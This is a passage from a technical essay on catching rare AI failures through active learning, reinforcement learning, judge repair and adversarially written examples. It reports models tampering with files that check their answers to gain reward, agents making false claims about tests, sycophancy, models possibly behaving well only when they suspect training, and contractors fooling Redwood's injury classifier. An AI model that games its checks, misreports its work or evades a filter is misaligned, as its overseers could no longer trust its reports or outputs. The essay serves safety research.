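| Balanced DAL, version 2 | DAL on equal numbers of comments predicted hateful and not hateful | 12% | 29% |

Least confidence and BALD, the two strategies based purely on uncertainty, recovered less of the omitted groups than random sampling did. Silcock and Löwe explain that the classifier confidently labeled hate speech against other groups as harmless, so these strategies seldom selected it.

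This can't be the whole explanation. Least confidence selected 69 hateful comments, about 27 of them from the omitted groups, while random sampling would have found only about a dozen in total but led to better recall. The classifier trained with least confidence also caught just 10% of the hate speech against Muslims, which was in its training data from the start. It evidently flagged too few comments across all groups, perhaps because most of its new training examples were harmless comments that looked borderline. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the lost recall, but the comparison used each classifier's default predictions.

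DAL trains a second classifier to tell labeled comments from unlabeled ones, and selects those it most confidently classifies as unlabeled. It picks five at a time and retrains after each group to avoid choosing 100 near-copies. Since it ignores the hate-speech scores, bias in those scores can't stop it from selecting comments from an unfamiliar group. It selected 101 hateful comments, 94 of them from the omitted groups. Ignoring the scores isn't enough by itself, since Core-Set also ignores them and did no better than random sampling. The researchers couldn't explain why.

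On a second task, the starting set hardly mattered. The rare class was news stories about world affairs and sports, and the starting set included world affairs stories but no sports stories. Every active strategy still recovered 86% to 91% of the sports stories, compared with 56% for random sampling. Least confidence had the highest F1, at 0.73. DAL reached 0.63 because it selected more irrelevant articles for labeling.

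The results probably differed because the classifier was better at recognizing the rare class on the news task. There, 50% to 60% of the unlabeled articles it predicted to be in the class really were, compared with about 10% on the hate-speech task. This explanation is plausible, but two tasks are too few to establish it. A developer can still check how many of the outputs the classifier flags are actually bad. If most are harmless, the classifier's scores are a poor guide to what it's missing, and more of the batch should go to outputs unlike those already labeled.

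Despite DAL's success, no strategy achieved precision above 0.2 on the hate-speech task, and a failure at a rate of 0.1% is more than ten times rarer than the hate speech was. The starting set was also an extreme case, since a real keyword search would probably have found at least a few comments about other religions.

A general-purpose language model can provide a broader starting set than keywords can. *LAUD* (2025) has a model classify every item without any examples, then collects labels for confidently classified items from each predicted class. This gives a balanced set without anyone reading the whole pool, but it probably favors obvious cases. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes the same approach and mentions having the model write the starting examples.

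How well this works depends on whether the general model can already do the task. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the general model's balanced accuracy ranged from 92% on a set of everyday images to 6% on a set of news articles. Their method combines the general model's predictions with those of a small classifier to decide which items people should label. It beat the older methods by a wide margin on everyday images, but on text it beat all of them in only one of ten comparisons on unseen data. Stronger language models should do better, and a developer can check this by labeling a few hundred of the outputs that the model flags.

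### How large the random share should be

Developers usually choose part of each batch at random for measurement, but this part contains few examples of a rare failure. If a developer uses 10% of 20,000 labels on randomly chosen outputs, those 2,000 labels will include about two examples of a failure that occurs in 0.1% of outputs, which is too few to estimate either the failure rate or the classifier's recall.

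Choosing the whole batch with the weighted sampling described in the section on measurement works better, because the same labels can then be used for both training and estimating the rate. Taking the 2,000 highest-scoring outputs would make it impossible to estimate the rate from those labels, because the rest of the pool would have no chance of selection. Silcock and Löwe point out that keyword searches have the same problem.

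The outputs used to judge the classifier also have to stay out of its training data, so every positive set aside for testing is one fewer for training. Kazerouni and colleagues describe how to divide labels between training and testing as an open question. The choice is hard when a developer has only a few dozen positives, but a team that trains on all of them won't know whether the new classifier is better than the old one.

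### What selection can't find

Active learning can't find more failures than the pool contains, and it mostly finds those the classifier already at least partly recognizes. Some of OpenAI's subcategories still had very few positives after several rounds, so Markov and colleagues used a language model to write more positive examples.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes the same weakness in two systems that keep updating a safety filter after deployment. One, Lattice, uses a separate classifier to find gaps in the filter, so the filter can't learn from an attack that both miss. The other, AdaptiveGuard, updates only when an input looks unusual, so harmful content that looks like ordinary traffic may never trigger an update.

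Scoring more outputs doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example of stratified sampling, the classifier left 100 of the 1,000 failures among the 980,000 low-scoring outputs. Those 100 are probably the ones the developer most needs, but finding each one takes about 9,800 random labels from the low-scoring group. A pool ten times as large would contain 1,000 such failures, but finding each one would still take about 9,800 labels.

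## When the model's own samples teach too little

Better selection can't help a developer whose pool contains almost no failures, and training the generator directly has the same limit. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces several outputs for each prompt, a reward function scores them, and the training update makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the update uses only these outputs, it can't directly correct a failure that doesn't appear among them.

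### How often a failure reaches the update

GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, makes this limit easy to calculate. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of G outputs. As *Where RL Breaks* (2026) explains, each output then receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

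Suppose the reward function penalizes every failure, and each sample fails independently with probability p. Then a group of G samples contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G.

| Failure rate (p) | Chance of a failure in a group of 16 | Chance in a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 3% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.0064% |

If 0.1% of samples show the failure, more than 98% of groups of 16 samples contain no example of it. The generator can still learn other things from those groups.

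If one output in a group of 16 is a failure and the other 15 earn equal rewards, the failure's advantage is −√15, or about −3.9. That is a strong correction, but it doesn't grow with the severity of the failure, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, and a penalty of a million has the same effect as a penalty of one.

Progress also slows as the failure becomes rarer. In the simplest case, training adjusts only the log-odds of failing, and the update skips the division by the standard deviation. The expected change in the log-odds at each step is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. When p is small, 1/p therefore grows by about the same amount at every step. Cutting the rate from 0.1% to 0.05% raises 1/p from 1,000 to 2,000, which takes 50 times as many steps as cutting it from 5% to 2.5%, which raises 1/p from 20 to 40. Each halving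 uses about the same number of sampled failures, but failures are 50 times rarer at the lower rate.

*RLVP* (2026) proposes also scoring the steps within each attempt, so that the model can learn more from groups of attempts with identical results. If four attempts to fix a bug all fail the final test, the one that ran the tests can still earn a bonus, and the one that used a destructive command can receive a penalty. This could help with a rare failure that has common warning signs, but the extra scores are useful only in situations the model reaches.

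### When a small average hides a large harm

It is sometimes reasonable to leave a rare failure alone. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, describes the conditions in *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. The developer can then train on decisions as they arise, because the mistakes made before the next retraining cost little. Christiano's target is for the total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, to grow no faster than

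ρ × k × √T

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. The average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. (The standard proof covers only simpler models than neural networks, for which Christiano's argument is informal.) But the limit is proportional to ρ, so it offers little comfort when one decision can do enormous damage.

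A failure that occurs in 5% of outputs and does 1 unit of harm each time does the same average harm per output, 0.05 units, as a one-in-a-million failure that does 50,000. But the two would affect training very differently. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 19.3 million outputs from 325 training runs on coding problems, or about 59,000 per run. A run of that size would include about 3,000 of the common failures and have a 6% chance of including even one of the rare ones.

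The failure may also become more common if training mistakenly rewards it. The model then produces more examples to reward, whereas penalizing a failure leaves fewer examples to penalize. If 15 of 16 attempts at a coding problem fail without cheating and one passes by tampering with the tests, the tampering gets an advantage of +3.9 and becomes more likely in later attempts.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of growth in an arithmetic game. Models could earn the reward by solving a puzzle or by editing the files that defined the puzzle and checked the answer. The researchers first trained the models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept solutions that passed the check, including the 1.2% that had cheated. The models then started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero. By the end, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated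 on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely next word and on 85.0% when it sampled normally. It did not learn to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning without first training on o4-mini's solutions.

Labeling a thousand random o4-mini solutions would have turned up about 12 cheats. The same check on the trained models, just before reinforcement learning, would have turned up almost none. Cheating later grew, but not in every model. Llama3.1-8B had the same first stage of training, and its cheating rate stayed near zero.

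The starting rate of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how soon it spreads. Deng and colleagues recorded when cheating first reached half of a model's outputs, and some models that began with higher rates took longer to reach that point. Writing more outputs per prompt made it happen sooner, presumably because larger groups are more likely to contain a rare cheat. They trained a simulator on ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the typical timing for eight training plans on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its median predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each plan. These results are encouraging, but the study covered only two known loopholes.

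OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in a commercial product. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favored mentions of goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the increase did not look especially alarming at the time. The habit spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, and many examples ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5, which had already started training when OpenAI found the cause.

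### Choosing labels to repair a judge

If later training can amplify a rare failure, a developer would like to find it before that training begins. Dandapanthula and colleagues study how to do this when a cheap automated judge supplies the reward. The true reward, h, might be a physician's opinion of a clinical note, and the judge's score, j, stands in for it. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a distribution of outputs, ρ, and get true labels for n outputs drawn from it.
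2. Use the labels to repair the judge, which gives a new reward, r.
3. Train the generator against r.

The usual choice for ρ is the current generator, π, which makes the labels on-policy. To see why that can fail, assume that training multiplies the probability of each output x by an exponential of its reward:

π_r(x) ∝ π(x) × e^(β r(x))

Here β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose the generator fails 0.1% of the time and the judge overrates failures by enough that β times the extra reward is 7. Training then multiplies the odds of failure by e^7, or about 1,100, which makes failures about as common as good outputs. Labels on the generator's own samples before training would have shown the judge to be right 99.9% of the time.

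*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward can be accurate on average and still cause large losses, because optimization concentrates on the outputs the reward overrates. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that quality collapsed under strong optimization when a reward put only its best responses in the wrong order, but soon came close to the best possible when the reward ranked the top 10% correctly and misjudged the rest.

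Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound on the damage:

loss ≤ (β / 2) × coverage factor × variance of (h − r) under ρ

The loss compares the trained generator with one trained on the true reward, counting both true quality and a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The variance measures the repaired judge's remaining errors on the kind of outputs the developer labeled. A constant error doesn't add to the variance, because it changes every score by the same amount.

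The coverage factor measures how badly the labels could miss the outputs that matter after training. In symbols, it is the largest value of

π_t(x) / ρ(x)

over all outputs x and over the models π_t that result from training on any blend of r and h. If an output has a probability of 0.01% under ρ and 50% after training, the factor is at least 5,000. A judge error that looks negligible in the labeled sample may then be disastrous.

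Envelope sampling chooses ρ to make the worst-case coverage factor as small as possible. For every output, it takes the highest probability that training on any plausible reward could give it, then rescales these values so that they add up to one. "Plausible" means within a set distance of the current judge. The calculation needs only the probability s that an output has after training against the unrepaired judge:

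envelope value = s / (s + (1 − s) × e^(−β σ(s)))

where σ(s) is the most that a plausible reward could raise this output relative to the rest.

The developer trains a copy of the generator against the flawed judge, then samples outputs from the copy, keeping rare outputs with higher probability than common ones. The copy produces the failures that the judge encourages, and the selection step stops the most common failures from crowding out the others.

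### How many labels on-policy sampling needs

A simplified model in the same paper shows how the labeling effort depends on the failure rate. The generator has one good output and K bad ones, whose probabilities add up to ε. The judge scores every bad output too high. Labeling an output corrects the judge's score for that output only, so the developer has to find and label all K bad ones.

Even if every label went to a randomly chosen bad output, the developer would draw repeats and need on the order of K log K labels to see all K bad outputs. No choice of ρ can improve on that order, and envelope sampling achieves it when the optimization is strong enough. On-policy sampling needs on the order of (K/ε) log K labels, because only a share ε of its labels go to bad outputs.

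Real labels teach a judge about similar outputs too, so it makes more sense to think of K as the number of kinds of failure than as the number of bad texts. If the kinds are equally common, the exact average for seeing each at least once is

K × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) / ε

Setting this equal to the running example's budget of 20,000 labels gives the lowest failure rate at which random on-policy labels would be enough.

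| Kinds of failure (K) | Bad outputs needed to see every kind | Lowest total failure rate for 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 29 | 0.15% |
| 100 | 519 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 7,485 | 37% |

The rate at which a model's own samples stop being useful therefore depends on how many forms the failure takes. The samples contain enough positives for the 5% failure even if it takes 100 forms. They contain about 20 positives for the 0.1% failure, which is enough for roughly seven equally common forms, but if it takes 100 forms, the developer would see only about 18 of them. The one-in-a-million failure is too rare for the samples to be useful even if it always looks the same.

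These rates are optimistic, since one example per kind is rarely enough and some kinds are much rarer than others. Selective labeling can lower them, but mainly for kinds that the classifier already recognizes.

### Two tests of envelope sampling

In their first experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether the notes were complete and gave credit for documented vital signs without checking that they were real. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked "completely normal". The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other made-up numbers, and the judge gave it full marks.

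Before training, 1.6% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra labeled eight notes in place of a physician, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions to fix the errors found on those notes. The researchers repeated this procedure three times with on-policy notes and three times with envelope samples, then trained the note writer against each repaired judge.

| After 128 training updates | On-policy labels | Envelope labels |
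|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra (0.651 before training) | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness according to the original judge (0.830 before training) | 0.875 | 0.852 |

A random set of eight on-policy notes has only about a 12% chance of including one with three invented vital signs. Even so, all the rewritten instructions told the judge to check notes against the transcript. The versions based on envelope samples gave invented numbers the lowest possible score, while the on-policy versions only reduced or capped the score. This lighter penalty may have kept fabrication worthwhile.

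The size of the effect is uncertain. Of the 38 bad notes in the on-policy group, 26 came from one of the three runs, and the 95% interval for the 19.8% rate is 4.7% to 42.2%. After 32 updates, both groups had a rate of 0.5%, so a short trial would have missed the problem. A single run with older models gave a similar result, with rates of 17.4% for on-policy labels and 0.2% for envelope labels. Language models supplied the reference judgments in both experiments, so neither shows what physicians would have thought of the notes.

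The second experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen3.8-27B chose between two answers to a trivia question after the user had suggested the wrong one. It had a fact sheet and was wrong only 3.1% of the time. The researchers set up the judge to reward agreement with the user. Using the formula above instead of training a model, they calculated that optimizing against the unrepaired judge would raise the error rate to 37.7%.

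The error rate was still above 33% with 256 on-policy labels, but 256 envelope labels brought it to 2.1%, lower than before optimization. On-policy sampling would find only about eight wrong answers in 256 draws, while about half of the envelope draws were wrong. Collecting all 116 answers, two for each of 58 questions, took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 on-policy draws. The ratio is close to 1/ε, as the simplified model predicts.

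This is a clean but artificial test of where to use labels. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers could compute the envelope exactly. For long texts, the developer has to draw candidates from the optimized copy and reject some. In simulations with strong optimization, this could take hundreds of thousands of candidates per accepted sample. The paper proposes a training method that avoids the rejections, but nobody has yet shown that it works for large language models.

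The theory also assumes that the true reward and the repaired reward are both fairly close to the judge, which a developer usually can't verify. Real training only approximates the exponential formula, but the clinical experiment used ordinary preference training and still produced the expected difference, so the method doesn't seem to depend on the formula being exact.

### Sampling from the model that the flawed reward would create

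A simpler approach is to skip the selection step and label random outputs from the copy trained against the suspect judge. In the clinical experiment, this worked at least as well as envelope sampling. After 64 updates, 29 of 192 notes contained three or more invented vital signs with on-policy labels, compared with four with envelope labels and one with labels on the copy's random outputs. The envelope had kept most of the copy's outputs, and the two methods had 17 of their 24 labeled notes in common. The clinical results therefore mainly support training a copy against the flawed judge, and provide little evidence about the value of the selection step.

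Selection matters more when the judge overrates some failures much more than others. Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated four bad outputs that the judge overrated by different amounts, giving them scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, optimization favors the first over the second by a factor of e^6, or about 400. Labeling samples from the optimized copy corrected the first score, but the other three outputs almost never appeared in those samples, so training against the repaired judge still went badly wrong. With 64 envelope labels, nearly all of the loss disappeared.

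Iterated RLHF has the same weakness. The first round of labeling can miss rare failures, and the next round catches whichever ones training on the flawed reward made most common. Correcting those may let the kind of failure that the reward overrates next most become more common. Training a copy of the model in advance exposes the first kind without releasing a model that has it, but doesn't guarantee that the labels will include examples of the others.

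An optimized copy can also hide a judge's mistakes. If the judge underrates ordinary good outputs, training moves the copy away from them, and its samples no longer show the error. On-policy labels would easily reveal it. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error the judge makes should label some outputs from both models, or use the envelope, which includes outputs the copy now rarely produces.

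### Restarting just before a known mistake

Another way to raise the failure rate, when training agents, is to start from the step just before a recorded mistake, as *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does. An agent may take dozens of steps before it reaches the situation in which it goes wrong, and most fresh attempts never reach that exact situation. Like DAgger, *MiRL* trains the model in situations the model has reached itself, but it returns to them deliberately.

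The researchers worked with Qwen3.5-4B on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal:

1. The agent attempted tasks in 2,017 environments. A stronger model flagged steps that were likely to lead to failure and replaced them with better ones, so that the attempt could continue and reveal later mistakes.
2. Another model sorted the 12,746 flagged steps into types. Eight types, such as making false claims about tests, covered 52.1% of them.
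3. The researchers took 80 examples of each type and reran the commands that led up to the mistake. They kept an example only if every command gave the same output as before, which left 219 of 640.
4. The agent made groups of 16 new attempts from each saved point. An attempt earned a reward only if it passed the task's tests and a judge found that its first five steps avoided the recorded mistake.

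At new restart points, the untrained agent repeated false claims about tests 26.7% of the time. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts has a 99% chance of containing at least one repeat. Training reduced the rate to 8.1%. Across the four types of mistake measured, repeats fell by an average of 43% according to one judge and 57% according to another. Only one judge supplied rewards during training, and the other also found a drop, so the agent probably didn't just learn to satisfy the first. But the second judge wasn't fully independent, because the same model had flagged the original mistakes.

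The agent also got better at complete tasks. It scored 51.8% on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark, compared with 47.4% for TMax-4B, the same base model trained by conventional reinforcement learning on a much larger set of environments. Tian and colleagues used 35% as many attempts. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the scores were about equal, at 21.3% and 20.6%.

Conventional training had made one of the mistakes more common. TMax-4B printed binary files as text at 21.9% of the relevant restart points, up from 4.1% before training. The training reward depended only on whether the task succeeded, so an attempt that succeeded despite the mistake still reinforced it.

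Training from the beginning of the selected tasks lowered the Terminal-Bench Lite score from 43.4% to 37.4%, because the tasks were harder and the agent failed every attempt in 42.9% of groups. Choosing prompts that lead to failure can therefore make training worse if the agent never produces a success to learn from. Starting just before the mistakes instead raised the score by 7.9 points, and rewarding the agent for avoiding them added another 6.5, though 42.2% of groups still gave no training signal under the full method.

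The evidence comes from one small model, and the team trained each version only once. The mistakes also weren't rare, as each of the eight types appeared in at least 6.9% of the environments. The experiment shows that recorded mistakes can become useful training situations, but it didn't test failures as rare as 0.1%. If the method works at that rate, finding only 20 failures in 20,000 labels would be less of a problem, because each failure could be used to generate thousands of new attempts.

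### Whether these samples resemble real failures

Failures from an altered model, or from an unusual starting point, may differ from those that users encounter. A classifier trained on them could learn features of these samples that have nothing to do with the failure.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) offers some evidence for this concern. The researchers trained a lie detector on text from leading commercial models and used it to oversee the training of Llama models. The detector became less accurate when the training data came from the Llama model itself, but the main problem seems to have been the mismatch between the detector's training text and the Llama model's training data. The false positive rate was lowest when both used text from other models. The researchers recommend an on-policy detector whenever the model trains on its own outputs.

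Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly warn that a reward model trained on a stronger model's best responses may learn superficial features of their style. They instead turn the examples into a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that another model checks one at a time. On health questions, a generator trained with a rubric based only on the prompts beat a stronger model 21.7% of the time. Refining the rubric with varied examples of excellent responses raised this to 34.4%. The model that wrote the rubrics also judged the comparisons, which may have inflated the gain. Still, a rubric has fewer ways to pick up an irrelevant quirk than a classifier trained on raw text. The clinical experiment used the same kind of fix.

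The answer to the objection also depends on what the samples are for. When the goal is to repair a reward before training, the samples should come from a copy of the model optimized against that reward, because they show the failures that training would encourage. Those failures don't need to resemble the model's current ones. With restarts, the model writes its own continuation from a situation close to one it reached before. The better scores on complete tasks suggest that what it learns from restarts carries over to ordinary attempts.

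The case is weaker for a filter that has to catch failures in current traffic. A developer can reduce the risk by taking harmless examples from the altered model too, so that the filter can't use the source of an output as a clue. Setting aside the few real failures for testing also makes sense. If the filter catches 18 of 20, its recall on such failures is probably between 68% and 99%. That range is wide, but a test of this size can still expose a filter that has learned only patterns specific to the altered model's outputs.

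Optimizing against a suspect reward makes a failure more common only if the reward favors it, and restarting requires at least one recorded case. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that when catastrophic behavior is extremely rare, finding one example may take too much computing power. A capable model might also behave well on purpose whenever it suspects it is in training. If no known reward encourages the failure and nobody has recorded it, people or other models have to write the first examples.

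## Writing and generating bad examples on purpose

Making bad examples can be worthwhile even when random sampling would eventually find some. If a label costs c and the failure has base rate p, finding one failure takes 1/p random labels on average and costs c/p. If making one costs m, then making is cheaper whenever

p < c / m

Redwood Research, which built the fan-fiction injury filter, had to choose between searching random samples for failures and having contractors write them. About 0.003% of the sentences that passed its first filter still contained an injury. The team estimated that finding one at random would take about 30,000 labels at 33 cents each, or $10,000. A contractor trying to write an injury that would get past the filter succeeded about once every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8.

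At those prices, c/m is about 4%, so writing examples is cheaper for any failure that occurs less than once in 24 outputs. Most of the saving came from looking for failures deliberately. Without the software that helped them, the contractors took 20 minutes per example, which would cost about $12.

The rule assumes that a made example teaches the filter as much as a found one. It may teach less, because people don't make the same mistakes as the generator. If a made example is worth only a share d of a found one, making pays when

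p < d × c / m

The table applies Redwood's prices to the running example. The third row assumes that a classifier selects what to label and finds one failure per 54 labels, the rate OpenAI's classifier achieved for self-harm.

| Failure and method of finding it | Cost of finding one | Value an $8 example needs, relative to a found one |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, random labels | $7 | 120% |
| 0.1%, random labels | $333 | 2.4% |
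| 0.1%, classifier-selected labels | $18 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000,000, random labels | $333,000 | 0.002% |

When one output in a million is bad, writing or generating a bad example costs far less than finding one, so it is the better choice unless the made example is almost useless. When the rate is 0.1%, the choice is closer, because selective labeling is cheap and a made example might well be less than half as useful as a found one.

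Nobody knows d in advance, and it changes as the collection grows. The thousandth variation on one idea adds very little. If the synthetic examples share some quirk that real failures lack, adding more of them can make the filter worse.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood's project is still one of the most detailed public accounts of writing failures by hand. Paul Christiano proposed it, and the team used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes that an AI system must never cause. They hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never described an injury.

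The generator read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A sentence failed if it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. Ziegler and colleagues counted illness, death, and anything that would leave a bruise or a cut as injuries.

Only 2.4% of the sentences the generator wrote for randomly chosen stories were injurious, so the team first changed the inputs. They searched for stories with passages where somebody probably got hurt, using rules such as the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near "bread". They deleted the original fourth sentence, had the generator write a new one, and paid people to label it. This raised the injurious share to 10% and cut the cost of each positive example from about $14 to about $3. The generator still wrote the sentences, but the stories were no longer a random sample.

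The classifier trained on this set missed so few injuries that random labeling could hardly find any more of its mistakes. The team therefore collected three further sets of examples designed to fool it:

- Contractors wrote stories by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a story if they believed it was injurious and the classifier put the chance of injury below 5%.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.
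- Contractors rewrote stories with software that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements.

Other people then labeled all of these examples.

| Training data | Labeled examples | Share injurious | Injurious examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched starting set | 166,210 | 10% | about 16,600 |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | about 700 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% | about 2,600 |
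| Rewritten with software | 4,904 | 62% | about 3,000 |

Labelers judged only 46% of the handwritten examples that contractors submitted as injurious to be clearly injurious, which shows how hard such examples were to write.

Finally, the team chose the strictest threshold at which raters still found the filtered sentences about as good as unfiltered ones. The filter rejected any sentence that scored above roughly 0.2%, which was 50% to 60% of the sentences the generator proposed.

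### What the made examples changed

Filtering with the first classifier, which was trained without any of the adversarial examples, reduced the injury rate from 2.4% to about 0.003%, an estimate that a later section explains. After training on all three sets of adversarial examples, the estimate was 0.002%, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. On a random test set with 2,447 injuries, every version of the classifier missed either two or three.

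The comparison was fair because Ziegler and colleagues trained every version on the same number of examples. Each adversarial example replaced one from the starting set, and by the end adversarial examples made up 11% of the training data. But a classifier that misses two injuries out of 2,447 can't get visibly better on a test of that size, so the result doesn't show that the adversarial examples were useless for ordinary traffic.

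They did make the classifier harder to fool. In a final comparison, contractors attacked the different versions without knowing which one they had.

| Average time to find a new failure | First classifier | Classifier trained on all three sets |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

An example took 13 to 22 minutes during data collection, but the team replaced the classifier partway through, so the final comparison is the better measure.

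Examples that fooled the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, but most examples that had fooled the earlier classifiers did not fool the last. Adversarial training had therefore fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed a little milder. In the worst of ten sampled examples that fooled the first classifier, one character told another to look at his hand because "It's your only one!" The worst of ten that fooled the last classifier only implied that somebody's father had died. The evidence for milder failures is thin because only one researcher rated these samples.

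Doubling the time an attacker needs is a modest gain for a project that aimed at near-perfect reliability. When the team announced the results, a reader pointed out that the filter had cut random failures by a factor of about 1,000, but a deliberate attacker needed only twice as long to find one. The researchers largely agreed and later added a note saying their announcement had been too positive.

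### The team's own verdict

After the team published the paper, one member spent about 40 minutes with the software and produced a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass. The team concluded that adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor removed the most blatant failures.

The researchers first blamed the examples. Contractors had instructions to write injurious stories that scored as low as possible, so they wrote stories on the border of what counts as an injury. Few of the examples were blatant, so the classifier got little practice with the failures that mattered most. Paying contractors for severity instead would have matched the goal better.

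The team also retrained the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted examples, and many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it. With small batches and frequent retraining, the classifier might have learned each trick quickly, so that contractors had to look for others. This is also the reason to label in rounds when failures are common.

Their third suspicion, the most worrying for anyone who makes training data, was that much of the apparent gain might have come from the classifier learning to recognize the marks of adversarial writing and becoming more likely to flag any text that had them. Such a classifier would do well against the same contractors using the same software, but would be no better on anything else.

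Another of their findings complicates this explanation. With a cutoff of 50%, the classifier rated more than 99% of the held-out software-assisted examples harmless, although most were injurious. It had evidently not learned to recognize them well, either by their marks or by their content. The two findings are compatible because the actual threshold was near 0.2%. Slightly higher scores would push many examples over that threshold while leaving them far below 50%.

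The classifier had only 304 million parameters and about 6,000 injurious adversarial examples to learn from. The team expected larger models to learn more from each example, which seems likely, so the project is weak evidence about what the same effort would achieve today.

### Having a language model write the examples

Redwood also tried to train a language model to attack the classifier, without success. The team later reasoned that if the attacker and the classifier start from the same base model, they have roughly the same knowledge, so the classifier should be able to learn to recognize any injury the attacker can reliably write.

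This argument applies to a filter that is already well trained. A new filter still needs examples of the failure it should catch. A language model can supply them if it can write the failure on request, even if it contains no information that the filter's base model lacks.

In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI couldn't find public data sets for self-harm or graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write the first examples. They also used these examples to train their labelers. To get variety, they filled a template with random details such as the narrator, the kind of text, the quality of the writing and a word to include. They could also use the template to forbid the phrase "self-harm", which presumably kept the classifier from relying on it.

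Generated examples helped again later, in the subcategories where active learning had found almost no positives. The team showed GPT-3 the few real examples they had, asked it for more, and had people label the results. They report a "nontrivial" improvement but give no figure.

For hateful content, 69,000 generated sentences raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure averages precision over all levels of recall, and 1 is perfect. The set paired insults aimed at groups of people with the same insults aimed at objects, so the harmless half may account for much of the gain.

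Markov and colleagues also generated twice as many examples as they had real labeled ones, and assumed that each had the label requested in its prompt. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. Earlier studies had found that similar data helped, but mostly when they started with only a handful of real labels. Markov and colleagues already had a large, carefully labeled set, and they suspect that adding wrongly labeled examples to it caused the decline.

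If Redwood's team had assumed that every paraphrase of an injurious story was also injurious, 79% of the labels would have been false. The share was this high partly because the team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, which favored those that had lost the injury. For example, if 80% of paraphrases kept the injury, and the classifier rejected 95% of those but accepted 90% of the others, only 18% of the accepted paraphrases would be injurious.

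Even so, they were cheap. At 21%, it takes about five labels to get one confirmed positive, which costs $1.60 at Redwood's prices, compared with $8 for an example written with the software. When writing is nearly free and the label is the main expense, the cost rule becomes simpler. If a share v of the generated examples are really bad, making them pays when

p < d × v

A developer facing a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time could accept a generator that produces that failure in only a fifth of its attempts, as long as each generated failure is worth more than about 0.5% as much as a real one.

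### How many generated examples to add

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) measured the effect of adding generated examples to a few real ones when training probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. They took from one to ten real spam emails and had GPT-4o-mini write similar ones.

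Their five best probes improved most with a twofold expansion, which raised recall by about ten percentage points at a 1% false positive rate, roughly the gain from doubling the number of real emails. A tenfold or twentyfold expansion did worse, especially when there were very few real emails. The researchers suggest that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style, and they noticed that some generated emails were nearly identical. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so expansion might have to be even smaller for a subtler failure.

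The limit depends on the variety of the examples as well as their number. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations to recognize three things: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions. The median number of examples a probe needed to reach half of its eventual improvement was 22 for high stakes and for harm, but 164 for instructions.

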